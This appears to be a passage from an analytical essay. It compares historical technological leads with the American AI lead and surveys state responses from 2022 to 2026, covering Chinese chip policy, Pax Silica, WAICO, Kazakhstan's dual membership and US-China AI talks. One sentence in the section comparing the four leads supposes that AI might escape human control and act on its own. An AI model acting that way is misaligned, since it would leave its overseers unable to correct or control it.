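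The American lead in military technology was easy to see in the 1991 war against Iraq. Television viewers watched guided bombs hit their targets, and Chinese officers studied the campaign closely. In 1993, China revised its military strategy to prepare for high-technology wars. It could not quickly match American aircraft carriers or alliances, so it concentrated on missiles and other weapons that would make it dangerous for American forces to approach its coast, an effort that took about two decades.

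China's defence spending grew by around 10 percent a year for much of that time. But its economy grew almost as fast, so the share of income it spent on defence changed little. Economic growth gave China the means to offset American power without the sacrifices that would make the motive clear.

No great power formed a military alliance against the United States. Many smaller states allied with it instead, and NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024, largely because countries in Eastern Europe feared Russia.

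Scholars still disagree about why no opposing alliance formed. Brooks and Wohlforth say the American lead was too large to resist. Walt and Chan give more weight to American conduct, while Levy and Thompson emphasize the difference between land and sea power. Fiammenghi considers whether a hegemon can avoid balancing by giving potential opponents benefits. Parent and Rosato would not have expected an alliance.

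Each explanation implies something different about AI.

| Why no alliance formed against the United States | What to expect from an American AI lead |
|---|---|
| The lead was too large to resist | Resistance grows if the overall American lead shrinks and fades if AI widens it |
| The United States did not seem threatening | American conduct matters more than the size of the lead |
| It was an offshore power that wanted markets | Few states resist unless AI threatens their territory or deterrents |
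| It gave other states benefits | Access to chips and models keeps partners loyal, and cutting them off drives them away |
| Great powers rarely rely on alliances anyway | China builds up its own AI and copies American methods, with little help from others |

The period after 1991 cannot show which row is right, because all these conditions held at once. The United States was very strong, far from the other great powers, fairly restrained towards them, and generous with access to its market.

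Scholars disagree about whether the unipolar period has ended. Brooks and Wohlforth treat the lack of serious balancing as evidence that the United States is still the only superpower. Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply published by the Cato Institute, calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past". If he is right, a rival can end a state's primacy without a grand coalition.

### How the four leads compare with AI

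The last two rows separate models from computing power, because they have behaved so differently.

| Lead | Size | What rivals could see | Time before a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British industry | About three times French output per person in 1860 | Most of it | Decades |
| The first dreadnought | Ten heavy guns instead of four | The ships, but not always the rate of building | Under 3 years |
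| The atomic bomb | A complete monopoly | That it existed, but not how many there were | 4 years |
| American forces after 1991 | Research budget alone equal to 80% of China's defence spending | Performance in war | Still disputed |
| American AI models | A few months | Released models, but not internal ones | Roughly 3 to 10 months for released models |
| American AI computing power | About 5 to 1 over China in 2025 | Large data centres, but not always who uses them | China has not matched it |

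AI models have spread faster than any of the earlier technologies. Computing power looks more like Britain's shipyards, since it takes years to build and helps its owner recover when a new method makes older products obsolete. A government that looked only at how quickly China copies models could therefore underestimate how long the American advantage might last.

Private companies own the most capable AI systems and decide, within the law, who may use them. This has no good precedent. Private companies sold dreadnoughts around the world, but navies commanded the ships, and the American government controlled its nuclear weapons from the start. The closest precedent is the English East India Company, which at one point had more soldiers than the British army. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British government took over the company's territories and army. This suggests that a state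 may not leave great power in private hands forever, although the company governed territory and AI companies do not.

AI may also speed up its own improvement. Machine tools helped Victorian engineers make better machine tools, but people still had to design and build each generation, so the supply of skilled mechanics limited the pace. None of the four leads could grow inside a laboratory through the invention's own work. AI might also escape human control and act on its own, which a battleship could not do.

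### How much can four cases prove?

Rivals clearly matched three of the four leads, and the fourth is in dispute. It would be easy to conclude that an AI lead will fade too. But suppose that 40 percent of all such leads actually lasted. If the cases were independent, the chance of finding that three out of three had faded would still be

0.6³ ≈ 0.22,

or 22 percent. It would take six faded leads in a row to push this chance below 5 percent. If only 10 percent of leads lasted, it would take 29.

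These four cases are not independent, because two of the leads were American, two were British, and American primacy in 1991 owed a lot to the Cold War, which the nuclear monopoly had helped to shape. They are also not a random sample, because all four involved great powers that survived to respond.

Including colonial wars weakens the pattern of rivals catching up with a technological leader. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed over 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost about 50 men. Britain then ruled Sudan, in name jointly with Egypt, until 1956. Such conquests are easily left off lists of arms races because no rival remains to catch up. A forecast based on Germany in 1909 and the Soviet Union in 1949 assumes that the states facing an AI leader will be about as capable of responding as those two were. That assumption is fair for China but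 much less safe for most other countries.

A few cases can still disprove a general rule. Britain after 1815 shows that a large lead does not always provoke a hostile coalition, and the Soviet bomb shows that one determined rival can end a monopoly without a coalition. The British bomb shows that an ally can spend heavily to copy the leader's technology and remain an ally.

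## How states have responded since 2022

In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the four years since, China has had considerable means to respond to the American lead in AI, while most other governments have had much less.

### China's chip funds

China was funding a domestic chip industry well before 2022. Its national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in May 2024. In January 2025 the fund's third phase helped set up a separate 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies. Bank of America expected Chinese capital spending on AI to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with the government supplying about 400 billion. These are sums raised or forecast, so actual spending may have been lower.

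China's second chip fund was 47 percent larger than the first. At the same growth rate, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan, so only 44 billion yuan, or 13 percent of the actual fund, was above the earlier trend. That share probably understates how much of the fund was a response to American power, because the 2019 fund itself followed American sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Still, much of the money is part of an industrial policy older than the AI race.

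China's production of advanced AI chips remains small. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Some private estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled components made in Taiwan. Nvidia sold China about a million of its weaker H20 chips in 2024, by a common estimate.

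### Turning away foreign chips

China's treatment of foreign chips is better evidence of balancing than the size of its funds. In July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. Reuters reported in November that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete.

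These rules are expensive. According to the Financial Times, Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than the H20 to do the same work, and some provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used them. A data centre that used 40 percent more electricity at half the price would pay 70 percent of its old bill, and the public would pay for the discount.

In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs agents to turn away the much stronger H200, although Beijing later approved some purchases. The chips Washington had licensed still weren't shipping in September, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). American conditions on the sales may explain part of the delay.

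Fear that Washington could cut off the supply of chips again explains Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H20s better than protectionism does. The rules help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but they hurt China's AI companies, which are at least as important to its economy. A government that only wanted cheap computing would have allowed the purchases. Accepting that loss to reduce dependence on the United States is internal balancing, even if the same officials are also happy to help Huawei.

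### Electricity and minerals

Power supply may be China's greatest advantage in AI, but very little of it was built to balance against American power. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, compared with about 50 in the United States. It would have built nearly all of this anyway, for factories, electric cars and air conditioning. Its plan to put data centres in western provinces with plenty of power dates from February 2022, eight months before the American chip controls.

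Chinese restrictions on mineral exports are easier to interpret, because their timing reveals what provoked them.

| Date | What China did | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Required export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use | Japanese and Dutch limits on chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New American chip controls, one day earlier |
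| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths | Donald Trump's tariffs, two days earlier |
| October 2025 | Extended licensing to some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | A wider American blacklist of Chinese companies |

China suspended the October rules the following month as part of a trade truce. The December 2024 ban is the clearest response to American technology policy, and it fits the definition of soft balancing if China meant it to make chip controls too damaging to maintain. The April 2025 restrictions were mainly a response to tariffs. They did far more damage to carmakers than to AI companies, and China would probably have imposed them even without a race for AI.

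### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Chinese policy has focused on using AI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the government published its "AI Plus" plan. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no target date for AGI.

China has also encouraged its companies to give their models away, an unusual way to pursue a decisive strategic advantage. The economist Alicia García Herrero, in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), argues that Beijing wants open-weight models to become the global default, so it does not need to match American spending on closed ones. She thinks the danger is commercial, because open weights make it hard to charge for a model, and the companies China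 relies on may not earn enough to fund its ambitions.

Some Chinese companies have larger aims. In September 2025, Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, presented superintelligence as the company's goal, a few months after it announced 380 billion yuan of spending over three years. Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This suggests that Beijing sees the models as more than cheap exports.

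Lack of computing power may also explain why China is not racing. A country with a fifth of the leader's computing power would be wise to concentrate on applications, whatever its long-term hopes. Seeing how China used a large supply of good chips would test this explanation. Its reluctance to buy H200s suggests that self-sufficiency currently matters more to it than speed. So China has been balancing against American control of the supply chain, but there is much less evidence that it is balancing against the prospect of an American superintelligence.

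### Pax Silica

The United States has organised a coalition of its own. Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore and Israel signed a declaration with it in Washington on December 12, 2025. The text, reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to frontier models. The signatories intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate to protect sensitive technologies. They committed no money, and the declaration is not binding.

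The Pax Silica text never mentions China, but American officials have done so openly. Gizmodo reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, told Politico that aligned economic policies could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Yet in the week of the first summit, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* describes that decision as hard to reconcile with the stakes outlined at the summit.

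Membership in Pax Silica grew quickly. India signed in February 2026, and about ten more parties, including the European Union and Kazakhstan, signed at a second summit on June 25. Thirty-five governments also signed a separate statement at that summit, committing to AI policies that favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

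By August, Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan but "few tangible outcomes". There was a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise customs and ports in Panama. A proposed investment fund would bring in SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates, but had announced no deals.

Pax Silica looks like external balancing, but against China rather than the United States, which leads in AI and organises the group. China dominates the refining of rare earths and showed in 2025 that it would use this position to put pressure on other states. The members of Pax Silica are pooling mines, factories and money to offset China's advantage.

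### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has responded by proposing a treaty organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang put forward the idea in July 2025 along with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI, according to an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Twenty-nine countries, twelve of them Asian and ten African, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on July 31, Fudan University (2026) reported.

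Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the terms of the organisation, known as WAICO. It deals only with civilian AI and is meant to coordinate technical standards, support open-source software and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave with a year's notice. A council takes decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote. If all 38 founding members joined and only the minimum of 26 attended, a proposal would need 18 votes, so China could not pass one with the support of only a few close partners.

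The agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it. China ratified it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) notes that it was the first of the 38 to do so.

Caixin Global (2026) reported that Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, regional cooperation centres, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. These offers are useful to poor countries, but they would not offset American power. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly packages projects China was already running with individual countries. She expects it to serve China more by winning support at the United Nations and opening markets for Chinese AI than by writing rules.

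That would make WAICO an attempt at soft balancing by China, but not by most of its members. A government can join to get free training and a cheap model without opposing the United States.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. No other country had joined both by late October, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

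The country needs American technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because it had to wait for an American export licence. Its main Kazakh-language models build on open weights from Meta. In June it signed framework agreements for a $10 billion group of data centres in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, planned to hold 100,000 chips. Construction has begun, but the government expects to open only 186 megawatts in 2027, and most of the $10 billion project is still at the planning stage.

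China borders Kazakhstan and is a large investor there. Fortune reports that Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the Shanghai conference, opened his speech in Mandarin and offered to host a WAICO regional office.

Washington objected. In August, Reuters described a draft State Department letter warning the 35 governments that had signed the June statement that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft was undated, and *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) noted a week later that the department had not publicly adopted it. But by October the department was saying openly that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in a competing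 project.

The word "substantively" leaves room for a compromise. Kazakhstan had signed the WAICO agreement but could not have ratified it before China did in November, so it might claim that it had not yet engaged in anything. It also mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American reactors, which gives it bargaining power, since expelling it would weaken a coalition meant to secure supplies.

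On November 9, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the partnerships as dual. So Kazakhstan, which had bet that the risk of expulsion was low, had gone nearly four months without being expelled. That is too short a time to show that hedging is safe, particularly since WAICO had barely started.

### Europe and the Gulf

After American export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two models, the EU stressed the importance of digital sovereignty, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Surprisingly, it moved closer to Washington within weeks. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed the declaration for the EU on June 25. The EU then opened talks with Washington on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity but insisted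 that its own laws were "not up for negotiation", Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported.

Europe's announced computing plans are much larger than what it has carried out. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €150 billion pledged by private investors. A firmer figure is the roughly €10 billion for public supercomputers and the AI centres around them between 2021 and 2027. This money helped build JUPITER, a German supercomputer that cost about €500 million and runs on some 24,000 Nvidia chips. European researchers now have their own machine, but the United States could still block the sale of chips for the next one.

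The European Chips Act of 2023 was meant to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030, but the EU's auditors expect 11.7 percent. The Commission proposed the law in February 2022 because a chip shortage had stopped car factories, not because it feared American AI. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a coherent European chip policy reduces the EU's bargaining power, even though the Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML.

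The United Arab Emirates gave up more to get closer to the United States. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to phase out Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A planned data center campus in Abu Dhabi would eventually use five gigawatts, but its first stage will use 200 megawatts.

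The UAE is the best case of bandwagoning for gain, because it gave up Chinese ties and got chips in return. Security also partly explains the bargain. The United States relaxed its chip controls for the UAE after the country supported it in the war with Iran, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The UAE does not follow the United States unconditionally. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should help design controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

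### India, Japan and South Korea

India signed the Pax Silica declaration at the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), that occasion was chosen because the initiative was always more about AI than about semiconductors. India's own AI programme is modest. In March 2024 the government approved about $1.25 billion over five years, much of it to give researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips that are mostly American. American cloud companies have announced far larger investments in India. India had already banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly border clash with China.

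By early 2025 Japan had committed about ¥1.7 trillion ($12 billion) to Rapidus, a company trying to make the most advanced chips with technology from IBM. This was part of a plan for ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by 2030. In July 2023 Japan also restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, in line with American policy, although China was the industry's largest market. Japan's willingness to risk those sales is good evidence that it is balancing against China.

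South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. His government proposed spending about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) on AI in 2026, three times the previous year's figure, and is paying Korean companies to develop their own foundation models. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and Korean companies. Some of the spending on Korean models may be insurance against losing access to foreign ones. But South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need and would have wanted a large AI industry even without that risk.

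### Russia and the middle powers

Russia joined WAICO as a founding member. Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, signed for it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists five other former Soviet republics as signatories. At the start of 2025, Vladimir Putin had ordered his government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI development, to deepen cooperation with China. Sanctions imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 cut it off from Western chips and left it few alternatives, so it would have turned to China even if the United States had been behind in AI.

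Middle powers have talked about forming a third group. At Davos in January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of working with other democracies to avoid a choice "between hegemons and hyperscalers", hyperscalers being the largest cloud companies. Canada had announced a technology partnership with Australia and India two months earlier, and it launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany in February. None of these arrangements pools enough computing power for a frontier model. Australia and India have also signed up to Pax Silica, as have Germany's EU partners, so most members of any third group would also belong to the American one.

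### Talks between the United States and China

While they organised rival groups, the United States and China also began to talk to each other about AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. They signed nothing at the time. In September, officials from both sides discussed AI during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

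Xi visited the White House on September 24 and urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, according to China's account of the meeting, the two countries could jointly prevent AI misuse. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while his officials discussed them in private. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI and planned another round of talks for November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

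This conduct does not fit balancing, alignment or dominance. A communication channel does not change either country's strength, China is not siding with the United States, and the United States is not dictating terms. Soft balancing comes closest, since a country that is behind gains from limits on frontier development and the leader has more to lose. That could explain why Xi asked for safeguards and Trump resisted them, but what the two governments agreed to would not slow either one down.

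Jervis's account of the security dilemma fits better, because rivals can share an interest in avoiding an accident or a misread attack while competing over everything else. Both sides may also have less cooperative motives. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, and China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

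### Which labels fit?

Each label below names the state that the policy is directed at. The last column gives the explanation that would most undermine that label.

| State | Conduct | Best label | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Subsidises domestic chips, turns away foreign ones and restricts mineral exports | Internal balancing against the United States, with some soft balancing | An industrial policy that began by 2014, and a tariff war |
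| Russia | Joined WAICO and works with China | Weak external balancing against the United States | Sanctions and the war in Ukraine |
| European Union | Joined Pax Silica, but builds public computing and defends its own laws | External balancing against China, with a little internal balancing against the United States | Old alliances and industrial policy |
| United Arab Emirates | Gave up Chinese ties for American chips | Bandwagoning with the United States for gain | Security cooperation |
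| India | Joined Pax Silica and subsidises access to chips | External balancing against China | A wish for American investment |
| Japan | Restricts equipment exports and funds Rapidus | Internal and external balancing against China | Reviving a declining chip industry |
| South Korea | Funds its own models and buys American chips | Mostly ordinary commercial policy | Fear of losing access to foreign models |
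| Kazakhstan | Joined both groups | Hedging | A foreign policy that has courted rival powers since the 1990s |
| Canada | Seeks partnerships with other middle powers | Soft balancing against the United States, mostly announced | A trade dispute with the Trump administration |
| United States and China | Talk to each other about AI risks | None | Protecting a trade truce and learning about each other |

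Old alliances predict much of this pattern. All six countries that first joined the United States in Pax Silica had close military ties with it long before 2022. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran, which joined WAICO, had long been hostile to the United States. American bases and sanctions alone would have predicted which group each of these ten countries joined.

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to about 26 in eight months. The size of the American lead does not explain the timing well, because the lag between American and Chinese models has been roughly constant since 2023. China's use of minerals as a weapon in 2025 is a better explanation, since it gave many importers the same problem at once. The same lag may have come to matter more as models became able to break into networks, but then the Pax Silica declaration would probably focus more on access to frontier models and less on dumping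 and overcapacity.

The older explanations, trade and alliances, do not easily account for three cases. The UAE had worked closely with both the United States and China, and it got American chips for choosing the United States. South Korea's alliance with the United States does not explain why its government is funding its own AI models when American companies already sell such models. China's case is the most important because neither trade nor alliances explains well why it refused chips that its own companies wanted. A lead in AI therefore seems to change what some states do, though it has rarely made them switch sides.

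Many states have taken no side. Even if every EU member counts as a signatory, probably fewer than 100 of the United Nations' 193 members have signed the American statement, the Pax Silica declaration or the WAICO agreement. The others may be hedging or leaving the problem to larger countries, and some may not have thought about it much.
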